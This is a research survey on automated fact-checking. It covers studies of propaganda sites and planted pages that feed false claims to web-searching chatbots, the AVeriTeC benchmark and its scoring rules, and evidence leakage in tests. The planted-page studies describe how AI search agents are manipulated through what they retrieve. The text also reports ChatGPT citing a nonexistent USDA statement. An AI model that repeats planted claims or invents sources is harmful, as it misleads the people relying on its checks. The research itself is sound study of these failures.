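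Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, a much lower figure than NewsGuard's, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers fault NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that repeated a claim in order to flag it as disinformation. Almost all the Pravda citations came from questions on details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, and the researchers conclude that gaps in coverage explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does.

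That is reassuring for ordinary users, who seldom ask about such details, but less so for fact-checking, because the claims that most need checking are often ones no reliable outlet has covered.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models with web search on those claims, using questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about a third of all its answers.

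One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI states that it had not, but Russian state media had reported that it had, and no mainstream outlet had covered the matter. Asked eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, from a plain yes to a reply that there was no evidence for it. The last kind included the fact that the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements. This argument from silence is a good one, because the institute would probably have recorded the capture, but Mistral made it only some of the time and so can't be relied on to make it.

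GDI suggests blocking known propaganda sites. When it tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to show that blocking doesn't work, but the result is what one would expect in a data void, since removing false reports doesn't add true ones.

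Experiments in which researchers plant the pages themselves give a cleaner measure. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, constructed 56 data voids and published one page for each. The page turned up in 31% of the answers from three popular assistants, and only 26.8% of the content that the assistants cited or used came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped little. The 31% overstates how often users would have been misled, because a page can appear in an answer without being endorsed. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, report that 13 models endorsed planted product recommendations at rates from 0% to 31.4%.

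A fact-checking system can choose a poor source even when reliable evidence exists, so data voids don't explain every failure. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from four AI assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Most of these sources were openly Russian state outlets and institutions, and the Pravda network made up only 1% of the hostile citations. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had better sources to choose from. The answers were generally factual, so this is evidence of poor source selection more than of false verdicts.

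The people who plant pages seem to be planning more. *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that draws on a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked plans from Russia's Social Design Agency for sites that look like Wikipedia and some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias went online before the hosting company blocked them. Plans written for a paying client may exaggerate, and they show intent rather than effect. Still, FEVER's assumption that the evidence collection is trustworthy would fail badly if the collection were a fake encyclopedia.

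### Can a system trace the source?

In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) respond directly to Glockner and colleagues. The AVeriTeC dataset of journalist-checked claims has no explicit source guarantee, but it records who made each claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a system can recover the claimant's reasons by asking questions and looking up the answers.

This supplies some of the missing context. But knowing who made a claim doesn't lead a searcher straight to squalene, and the annotators wrote their questions with the fact-checking article in front of them, after a journalist had done the tracing. In a check of 20 claims, Google searches using the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence for nine. With the annotators' questions, they would have found it for 16, so much of the difficulty evidently lies in knowing what to ask.

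AVeriTeC also suggests that some of Glockner and colleagues' proportions may not hold for other sets of claims. Fact-checkers relied on the source being satirical for only 1.8 to 3.6% of AVeriTeC's claims, depending on the part of the dataset, but relied on the source not being credible for 14 of the 75 claims above. The categories differ, since satire is only one kind of unreliable source, and the claims come from different outlets. Snopes supplied half of Glockner and colleagues' sample, while AVeriTeC draws on 50 organisations, with Africa Check and PolitiFact the largest contributors.

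Newer systems examine sources as a separate step. *Althea* (2026) has one module that evaluates the source of a claim and another that looks for existing fact-checks. *MEDIAREF* (2026) collects background checks on publishers, including their ownership, political leaning and record of accuracy, because systems often take the evidence they retrieve at face value. According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), automated fact-checking has traditionally lacked this kind of source criticism.

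Background checks on sources should help against planted pages, and against satire if the system finds the article that started the rumour. They help less with a claim like the one about bank accounts, where the claimant misread real tax legislation that would pass any background check.

*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested systems on 84 false health claims of this kind, each citing a real study. One example is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, which cites an experiment with a related drug, chloroquine, in cell cultures. The systems received the relevant passages from the source, including ones that reveal the gap between study and claim, such as the use of cells rather than patients. Fact-checking models that scored 82 to 91% on their own datasets still labelled 37 to 56% of these false claims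 "supported".

General language models did worse with the study than without it:

| Model | False claims called true, no evidence (%) | False claims called true, with the study's passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 27.4 |

The first column probably overstates the models' ability, since fact-checks of these claims were already online and may have been in their training text. Llama 2's perfect score is also misleading, because it called 69.3% of true claims false as well. The results in the second column are harder to dismiss. Given the passages, the models seem to have noticed that the study was on the right subject and that its findings leaned toward the claim, but missed that they weren't enough to support the conclusion. Asking the models to look for fallacies didn't solve the problem, since they then found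 fallacies in 78 to 99% of the true claims too. These models are two or more years old and current ones would probably do better, but the experiment shows that a system that finds the source must still judge whether it supports the claim.

Today's search agents weaken one part of the 2022 argument. Glockner and colleagues were writing about systems that search for text contradicting the claim, but an agent can search for where the claim came from. Claude repeated the Russian statement on Volnoye but added that every report it had found went back to the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. Tracing apparently separate reports to one interested party is a large part of a fact-checker's work. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%, so agents can do this but are far from dependable at it.

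It is harder to show that agents can do this for new claims in general, because they can get old ones right by finding an existing fact-check or relying on memory. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking source in about 89% of chats. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the supporting evidence step by step and found that models often kept their verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a test on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims, concludes that even with such help available, reasoning and web search are not enough by themselves. A fair test would use false claims that no one has yet checked, leave their context attached, and report results separately for claims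 with and without counter-evidence.

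## AVeriTeC: testing on claims that journalists have checked

A fair test of a fact-checking system would use false claims that people really made, along with their context. AVeriTeC, which FEVER's organisers released in 2023, meets much of this standard. It records who made each claim, when, and which place it concerns. But it leaves out claims that nobody has checked yet, because the organisers took all its claims from journalists' fact-checks.

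### From a fact-check to a test item

Many fact-checkers add a tag called ClaimReview to their articles. It records, in a form that programs can read, what the claim was, who made it and how the fact-checker ruled. Google runs a search service over these tags, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues used it to collect 8,000 articles. They threw out 537 duplicates and 802 articles that had gone offline or sat behind a paywall. Annotators at the company Appen worked through the rest:

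1. An annotator picks out the article's main claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, is useless without a country.
2. A second annotator breaks the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages and gives a verdict. The search tool shows only pages from before the claim (going by Google's estimate of their dates), and the fact-check itself doesn't count as a source.
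3. A third annotator, who hasn't seen the fact-check, reads only the claim with its questions and answers, gives a verdict and writes a justification.
4. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If the new verdicts differ too, the organisers drop the claim.

They also dropped predictions, opinions, and claims that fact-checkers had to settle by examining a picture, video or recording. That last rule probably excludes many claims, since about 80% of recent fact-checked claims involve media. The final dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 organisations that publish in English, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim.

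About a quarter of the claims needed the second round. Glockner and colleagues had found that the evidence in older datasets often made sense only to someone who knew the story behind the claim. An annotator who has never seen the fact-check can't fill in that story, so step 3 catches much of this evidence. But the dataset leaves out claims that fail twice. These are presumably the ones that careful people read differently, so the dataset has a smaller share of ambiguous claims than the stream it came from.

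### Four verdicts

AVeriTeC uses the usual three verdicts, calling the third "not enough evidence", and adds a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The fourth covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out.

In November 2020, the American congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The annotators found that total emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They chose the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Systems understandably have trouble with this verdict, since many people would call the claim supported after a 12% fall over ten years.

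The organisers added new test claims for competitions in 2024 and 2025. The table gives each verdict's share in per cent:

| Part of the dataset | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting/cherry-picking | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (to August 2020) | 3,068 | 27.6 | 56.8 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Development (to October 2020) | 500 | 24.4 | 61.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Original test (to December 2021) | 1,000 | 25.5 | 62.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
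| Added in 2024 (to August 2023) | 1,215 | 17.3 | 66.5 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Test for 2025 (claims from 2024) | 1,000 | 22.2 | 71.9 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Most of the claims are false, as in other collections of fact-checks, even though Schlichtkrull and colleagues kept every claim rated "true" or similar that they could find from the period. A program that always answers "refuted" therefore gets 61% of the development verdicts and 72% of the 2025 verdicts right. Any verdict accuracy on AVeriTeC should be compared with those figures.

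To test how much the verdicts depend on the annotators, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group find new evidence for 100 claims and judge them again. Agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four verdicts, so the two groups gave the same verdict on about 71 of the 100 claims (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.619 = 0.714). FEVER's 0.6841 is a Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each verdict. AVeriTeC's Fleiss' kappa is 0.503, so annotators agreed less on real claims than on FEVER's rewritten Wikipedia sentences.

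### Two ways to score evidence

FEVER's scoring program looks for exact sentences, which works because every system searches the same copy of Wikipedia. On the web, the same fact may appear on hundreds of pages in different words. AVeriTeC's original rule therefore measures how closely a system's question-answer pairs resemble the gold ones, using METEOR, the word-matching measure that the CheckThat! lab also used. For one claim, the evidence score is

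*u* = (1/|*Y*|) × max Σ *f*(*ŷ*, *y*) *X*(*ŷ*, *y*)

where

- *Y* is the set of gold pairs and |*Y*| is their number;
- *ŷ* runs over the first ten pairs that the system returned, and *y* over the gold pairs;
- *f*(*ŷ*, *y*) is the METEOR similarity of two pairs, from 0 to 1;
- *X*(*ŷ*, *y*) is 1 if the program matches *ŷ* with *y* and 0 if it doesn't, and each pair can have only one partner.

The program uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the highest total, so the measure is called Hungarian METEOR. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims for which a system's verdict is right and *u* is at least 0.25. Unlike the FEVER score, it requires evidence for every verdict. A version of the first baseline that did no searching scored 2%.

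In 2025 the organisers replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the gold evidence into single facts and judges which of them the system's evidence supports:

recall = gold facts that the system's evidence supports / all gold facts

A system now needs a recall above 0.5. Ev2R can also measure precision, but the organisers leave it out so that systems don't lose points for adding background.

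One of AVeriTeC's own examples shows what each rule rewards. Two annotators were checking how much alcohol South Africans drink compared with people in other countries, and they asked different questions. The last column is an invented wrong answer, for comparison:

| | Gold evidence | Other annotator's evidence | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Where did South Africa rank in alcohol consumption? | What's the average alcohol consumption per person in South Africa? | Where did South Africa rank in alcohol consumption? |
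| Answer | In 2016, South Africa ranked ninth out of 53 African countries. | 7.1 litres. | In 2016, South Africa ranked second out of 53 African countries. |
| METEOR score | | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Ev2R recall | | 0 of 3 facts | 2 of 3 facts |

The METEOR figure for the other annotator's evidence works out like this, with the measure's usual settings:

1. That evidence has 12 words, and five of them ("alcohol", "consumption", "in", "South" and "Africa") also occur in the gold evidence, which has 19.
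2. METEOR gives recall nine times the weight of precision, so the basic score is 5 / (0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 12) = 0.273.
3. It then takes off a penalty for scattered matches. The five words form three separate runs, so the penalty is 0.5 × (3/5)³ = 0.108, and the final score is 0.273 × (1 − 0.108) = 0.24.

If this were the claim's only gold pair, the other annotator's evidence would fall just below the cutoff and earn no point. Some programs count the question mark and the full stop as words, which raises the score to about 0.27, enough to pass. The wrong answer passes easily with either method because it differs from the gold evidence by one word.

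Suppose Ev2R's language model finds three facts in the gold evidence: the ranking is for 2016, it covers 53 African countries, and South Africa came ninth. The figure of 7.1 litres supports none of them. Akhtar and colleagues give the South African example as a reason for changing the rule, but recall still measures everything against one annotator's evidence. Ev2R penalises different wording much less than a different route to the same conclusion. The wrong answer could even pass with two facts out of three, though it would score zero if the model treated the ranking as a single fact.

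Schlichtkrull and colleagues also measured how well people do on the METEOR rule. When two sets of annotators separately collected evidence for the same 100 claims, their question-answer pairs had an average METEOR score of only 0.22, and their questions alone scored 0.28. The cutoff is 0.25, so a careful person entering the contest would often have received no credit despite finding good evidence. Many of the low scores occurred because annotators used different sources to reach the same verdict or worded the same question differently.

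The first baseline's evidence had a METEOR score of 0.21 against the gold evidence, almost as high as the people's, but its low scores came much more often from wrong evidence. METEOR doesn't distinguish wrong evidence from acceptable evidence that differs from the gold. The cutoff also matters a lot. The baseline's AVeriTeC score was 15% with a cutoff of 0.25 and would have been 23% with a cutoff of 0.2.

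Requiring evidence does catch made-up sources, though. ChatGPT correctly answered "supported" to the claim that a cup of dandelion greens has 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A, but it backed this with a US Department of Agriculture statement that doesn't exist. ChatGPT's verdicts were better than the baseline's, with a macro-F1 of 0.39 against 0.23, but its AVeriTeC score was lower, at 10%.

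### The 2024 competition

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first competition, in which 21 teams ran their systems on about 2,200 hidden claims. Eighteen beat the baseline score of 11%. The winner, a team from the Technical University of Darmstadt, scored 63% using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A team called HUMANE came second with 57%, using the open model Llama 3.1.

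The Darmstadt system's evidence matched the gold evidence at 0.34, well above the 0.22 that two groups of people managed. The system had more chances to match, because it returned more than nine question-answer pairs per claim while the annotators wrote fewer than three, so its higher score doesn't mean it was better than people at finding evidence. Even repetition can raise a score. When the organisers made the baseline submit each question three times, its AVeriTeC score rose by half a point.

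The organisers also checked whether systems had made up their answers. For each of the top four teams, they took 20 answers that an automatic check hadn't been able to confirm and compared them with the pages the team had cited. The pages backed all 20 of the Darmstadt answers, 19 of HUMANE's, 17 of the third-placed team's and 12 of the fourth's. Since these were the most doubtful answers, invented evidence doesn't seem to explain the high scores. The material that teams could search included fact-checks of some of the claims they were checking, which may explain a little of the high scores. The organisers removed these fact-checks afterwards.

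### Why the winning score was 33% in 2025

The best score in 2025 was 33.17%, about half the 2024 figure, but the two come from very different tests:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | About 2,200, up to August 2023 | 1,000, all from 2024 |
| Evidence rule | Hungarian METEOR of at least 0.25 | Ev2R recall above 0.5 |
| Models | Any | Open models that fit on one graphics processor with 23 GB of memory |
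| Time per claim | No limit | One minute on average |
| Winner | 63% | 33.17% |
| Baseline | 11% | 20.23% |

Akhtar and colleagues wanted systems that other researchers could rerun and that fact-checking organisations could afford. Seven teams built such systems, and six beat the 2025 baseline, a cut-down version of the HUMANE system, which had scored 57% the year before. The winner, a Czech team called CTU AIC, used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

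The organisers also ran the winning system with GPT-4o in place of Qwen, and it scored 26.90%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it scored 31.76%. Nobody had adapted the system to those models, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the limit on model size lowered scores by 30 points.

The new evidence rule probably lowered scores much more than the old one did. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports that the 2024 winner got 72.4% of verdicts right on the development claims. Its AVeriTeC score on the test claims, under the old rule, was about 9 points lower. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that HUMANE's 2025 system got 69.2% of verdicts right on the development claims. Its AVeriTeC score on the test claims, under the new rule, was 27.07%, about 42 points lower. These gaps seem to come from requiring matching evidence, but they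 are only approximate because the development and test claims differ.

The rule also changed how teams built their systems. Yoon and colleagues found that returning ten single sentences gave an Ev2R recall of 0.374, while returning ten whole documents gave 0.522. Having a language model summarise the documents and rewrite them as answers raised recall to 0.556. Longer evidence covers more of the gold facts and is not penalised, because the rule, like the FEVER score, does not measure precision.

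### Which claims systems get wrong

The table breaks the AVeriTeC score down by verdict and by type of claim, in per cent:

| Claims | 2024 winner | 2024 average | 2025 winner | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64 | 36 | 18 | 22 |
| Refuted | 73 | 32 | 40 | 28 |
| Not enough evidence | 12 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Conflicting/cherry-picking | 19 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| What someone said, word for word | 64 | 31 | 49 | 25 |
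| What position someone holds | 58 | 24 | 46 | 36 |
| Events and properties | 64 | 29 | 40 | 30 |
| Causes | 64 | 29 | 41 | 30 |
| Numbers | 58 | 29 | 17 | 16 |

No system in 2025 scored above 10% on either of the two rare verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". The 2025 test set has about 42 claims with the first verdict and 17 with the second, so the winner's scores of 10% and 6% come to four claims and one claim. Some teams never used these verdicts. Papelo, which had also competed on FEVER, came fifth in 2024 after barring its model from using them because it predicted them too often. This is sensible in a contest, since a team that never uses them loses at most six points in a hundred on the 2025 claims, but it's a bad decision for someone checking rumours. Cherry-picking is a common way to mislead people, and a system that can't return "not enough evidence" will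 make accusations it can't back up.

Akhtar and colleagues describe claims about numbers as more straightforward to verify than most, yet the 2025 winner scored only 17% on them, against 40% or more on every other type. Claims about numbers also make up 39% of the 2025 claims, up from 24% of those added in 2024. Akhtar and colleagues think the change to Ev2R contributed to the low score, and the South African example suggests how. A system that gives a wrong figure loses credit for one word under METEOR but can lose credit for a whole fact under Ev2R. If so, systems may already have been returning wrong or different figures before the change.

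### How much the knowledge store helps

Searching Google for thousands of claims is expensive, so the organisers give teams a knowledge store, a set of web pages for each claim. For the 2025 claims, each claim's set averages 1,019 addresses, of which 593 yielded readable text. The organisers had ChatGPT write search queries and kept the top results that Google dated to before the claim. They also searched for similar events, people and places to add plausible but useless pages.

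Many of the queries draw on the answer. They include the annotators' questions, the annotators' answers, rewordings of both, and the passage from the gold evidence that best matches the claim. To see what difference this makes, Akhtar and colleagues went back to the 20 claims on which Schlichtkrull and colleagues had tested Google searches:

| What they typed into the search engine | Claims with complete evidence |
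|---|---|
| The claim | 6 of 20 |
| Machine-written questions as well | 9 of 20 |
| The annotators' questions | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries behind the knowledge store | 19 of 20 |

The organisers then add the annotators' own source pages, so the store has complete evidence for every claim.

Finding the right passage among hundreds of pages is still hard, and Papelo found in 2024 that the software had failed to extract the text of at least one gold page for 297 of the 500 development claims. But someone has already done the hardest part, working out what to ask. In 2025 CTU AIC won by searching the store using only the claim. On the live web, the same query would have found complete evidence for 6 of the 20 claims. An AVeriTeC score from the store is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do if it had to search the web itself.

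Systems can also compete without the store. Papelo searched Google directly in 2024 and scored 48%, two places above the next team that did so. (It is hard to know how the store would have changed that result, since direct search can find good evidence that doesn't match the gold evidence.)

### Claims with pictures

AVeriTeC leaves out claims that depend on images, but the organisers' 2026 competition covered them. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 claims that combine text with one or more pictures. Journalists had checked all of them, and annotators recorded evidence and verdicts much as they had for AVeriTeC. For 67% of the test claims, fact-checkers had used reverse image search, which finds other pages with the same picture.

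Scoring uses Ev2R with a lower cutoff of 0.3. If a piece of gold evidence includes a picture, the system has to return one that the judging model rates at least 8 out of 10 for similarity. Teams could use any model, and the strongest used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. All six teams beat the baseline, which scored 11.36%. HUMANE won with 54.55%, ahead of ADA-AGGR with 53.69%, a difference of three claims out of the 352 in the test set.

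HUMANE's result is partly due to plain engineering. Many pages in the knowledge store were empty or held only menus and cookie notices, so the team fetched them again with better software and got 24% more text about the claims and 16% more about the pictures.

The winning score can't be compared with the 33.17% from 2025, since the cutoff is lower and the models are far larger. The mix of verdicts differs too, with 78% of the test claims and 95% of the training claims refuted. Systems again did badly on the rare verdicts. HUMANE got none of the claims with not enough evidence right, and two of the roughly seven with conflicting evidence.

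### What people made of the evidence

After each competition, members of the teams rated a sample of one another's evidence. They judged how much of the gold evidence it covered and how relevant it was to the claim. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and the automatic evidence score, where 1 means that both put the evidence in the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Competition | Evidence rule | Coverage | Relevance |
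|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Hungarian METEOR | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2025 | Ev2R | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2026, with pictures | Ev2R, adapted for pictures | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2026, one person against another | None | 0.50 | 0.53 |

In 2024, the score that decided whether a correct verdict counted was unrelated to how people judged the evidence. The organisers noticed that one system's evidence gave different numbers from the gold evidence, contradicting it, but still scored highly because the wording was similar. Ev2R is a clear improvement, but it's still noisy. People agree with each other only moderately, so perhaps no automatic score could do much better than 0.5.

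Human and automatic scoring produced similar overall rankings, but the automatic score for a single system can still be badly off. For HUMANE's evidence in 2026, the correlation between human and automatic coverage scores was only 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text, and the automatic score required images wherever the gold evidence had them, while human raters often thought the text was enough. First and second place were only three claims apart, so the order is weak evidence of which system is better.

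The raters also gave their own verdict on each claim, using only the evidence that the system had found. When they judged the evidence insufficient, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" in 72% of cases in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The samples are small (278 ratings in 2024 and 198 in 2025), but the results were similar in both years. Systems make the same mistake on FEVER. Some of these verdicts may have been correct because the model had learned the answer in training, but the evidence shown to the reader still didn't justify them.

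### Verdicts alone, and stronger models

Many papers report only the share of AVeriTeC verdicts that a system gets right, without asking for matching evidence. Those figures are much higher than AVeriTeC scores and can't be compared with them. Putta and colleagues collected several for the 500 development claims:

| System | Evidence | Verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "refuted" | None | 61.0 |
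| GPT-4o | None | 53.2 |
| 2024 winner, with GPT-4o | Knowledge store | 72.4 |
| HUMANE 2024, with Llama 3.1 | Knowledge store | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o with web search | Web, no date limit | 74.6 |
| ClaimCheck, with a small Qwen model | Web, before the claim's date | 76.4 |

Without evidence, GPT-4o did worse than a program that rejects every claim. The best systems beat that program by about 15 points, a smaller gain than "76%" suggests. ClaimCheck's model has only four billion parameters, and a version eight times as large did no better on a sample of 100 claims. Two sets of annotators working independently gave the same verdict on about 71 claims in 100, so some of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreement that no system could resolve. The published verdicts should be more reliable than that, though, because each passed the blind second check.

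Newer models know much more. Usmanova and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same instructions in three conditions on 63 AVeriTeC claims:

| What the model saw | Verdicts right | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 51 of 63 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| The claim and evidence from a simple word-matching search | 24 of 63 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| The claim and the gold evidence | 55 of 63 | 87.3 | 71.2 |

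Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model, since only the evidence changed. The second and third rows support this, although a good search would presumably have done less damage than word matching. The first row complicates the conclusion, because the model got only four more claims right with the gold evidence than with no evidence at all. The claims with public labels date from October 2020 or earlier, so the model probably remembered the facts or the fact-checks, a problem that researchers have since studied. Poor evidence then seems to have led it to abandon correct answers, so these claims test whether Opus 4.8 can ignore bad search results more than whether it can find out the truth.

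### Will there be enough new claims?

One remedy is to keep testing on new claims, which requires fact-checkers to keep publishing and tagging fact-checks. In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview and six other kinds of tag in its search results because people seldom used them. Until then, a search could show a fact-check with the claim and the ruling beside it. Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that fact-checkers got no warning. A Google spokesperson called the change a "minor cleanup" that had no effect on traffic, according to Poynter (2025).

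The change doesn't affect how AVeriTeC gets its claims. Google said the tags would still be used outside its search results, and the documentation for its *Fact Check Tools API* still includes the claim search that Schlichtkrull and colleagues used. For VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues collected about 398,000 tagged fact-checks published up to 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the announcement. They plan to add new claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028. Their total doesn't show whether fact-checkers are tagging less than before, which they might well do now that the tag no longer makes their articles stand out in Google's results. Bill Adair of Duke University, who has long promoted ClaimReview, has urged fact-checkers to keep tagging.

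Funding looks like the bigger threat. In *2025 census*, Ryan (2025) counted about 6% fewer tagged fact-checks than in 2024. She published that figure a week after Google's announcement, so the announcement can't have caused the drop. In *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), she counts 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, the year Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped.

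A decline on this scale won't prevent anyone from building an English test set, since the organisers needed only 2,000 articles to produce the 1,215 claims they added in 2024. VeriTaS needs far more articles because it covers 54 languages and discards most of the fact-checks it collects. The decline would affect it first in languages where only one or two organisations check claims.

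## Evidence and memory from after the claim was made

Anyone who tests a system on an old claim knows more about that claim than people did when it was new. In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. On 27 May 2021 it allowed the posts again, because the idea of a laboratory origin had begun to attract serious attention. A careful fact-checker would have described the evidence for the same claim differently on those two dates. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this case to show how one accuracy figure can mislead, because a system that gets such a claim "right" today may have reasoned from what people could read in April 2020 or may have repeated what emerged later.

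Information from after a claim was made can enter a test in two ways. A search can return pages published after the claim, and the training text of the language model that gives the verdict may describe the outcome. Testers can try to filter out the later pages, but they can't filter out what the model has already learned.

Researchers also disagree about which evidence appeared too late to use. Glockner and colleagues count evidence as leaked if it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. AVeriTeC's rules, like Lu and Setiawan's, exclude anything published after the claim. Suppose a rumour about a new tax appears on Monday, the ministry denies it on Tuesday and a fact-check appears on Friday. The stricter rule excludes the denial, but the looser one allows it. The stricter rule suits a system that has to give a verdict as soon as a claim appears, but it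 leaves the system with less evidence than a journalist would have.

### Search results that contain the answer

Many of the Google search results that MultiFC pairs with its claims are fact-checks or reports of them. For the claim that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on an island, one result from the site Truth or Fiction called the story a hoax. Removing fact-checking sites doesn't remove all of their findings, because other sites repeat them. For the claim that the singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, one result from Pinterest described the story as fake news.

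Glockner and colleagues searched the results returned for 16,244 false or misleading claims, using a list of fact-checkers' addresses and telltale phrases, and flagged 69.7% of the claims as having leaked evidence. When they checked samples by hand, they found at least one leaked result for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. If both samples are typical, about 77% of the claims have leaked evidence (0.697 × 0.97 + 0.303 × 0.32).

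They then trained BERT to predict the verdicts on PolitiFact's claims and scored the 2,111 test claims with leaked evidence separately from the 606 without. The table gives F1-micro, which equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one verdict:

| What the model saw | Claims with leaked evidence | Claims without |
|---|---|---|
| Titles of the search results | 54.6 | 21.6 |
| Titles and text of the search results | 59.2 | 23.0 |
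| The claim as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |

The model lost more than half its score when the search results no longer contained the answer. On claims with leaked evidence, it did just as well without seeing the claim, and the titles alone were nearly enough. This helps explain why Hansen and colleagues' models could do without the claim.

Claims with leaked evidence might be easier, so Glockner and colleagues also tested the model on the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence. This confirmed the effect. The gap was smaller for claims from Snopes (68.7 against 57.2). Most Snopes claims in the dataset are false, so a model can do fairly well on them by answering "false".

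### AVeriTeC's safeguards

AVeriTeC's organisers designed it with this criticism in mind. Besides barring the fact-check and later search results as sources, they put the training, development and test claims in date order, so that evidence for a training claim wouldn't give away a later test claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that this also guards against models answering from memory, because if a model's training text ended before the first test claim, it can't cover any of them. But the original test claims run from the end of October 2020 to December 2021, and current models have training text from well after that, so the ordering doesn't provide this protection for them.

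Schlichtkrull and colleagues call their protection against later evidence approximate. When annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days after the claim. Google's publication dates are also estimates. About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. Annotators were supposed to look first at the documents the fact-check linked to and use the date-limited search only when those didn't have the answer, so some later pages may have got in through the links.

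In the 2024 competition, a date-format error let pages published after the claim into the knowledge store for some of the 1,215 new test claims. The organisers didn't think this had much effect on any particular group of teams, and they released a corrected store.

### Why search engines' dates can't be trusted

Limiting a search by date works only if the search engine knows what was on a page at that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers are now known. Forecasting tests have the same need as fact-checking tests, since a system asked in 2021 whether another country will join NATO by 2024 mustn't read the news from 2023. For each question, they fetched about 100 pages that Google and DuckDuckGo dated to before the question opened. A language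 model then graded how much each page gave away:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's grades matched those of people on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade. El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information got through:

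- A website updates a page but keeps its old date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
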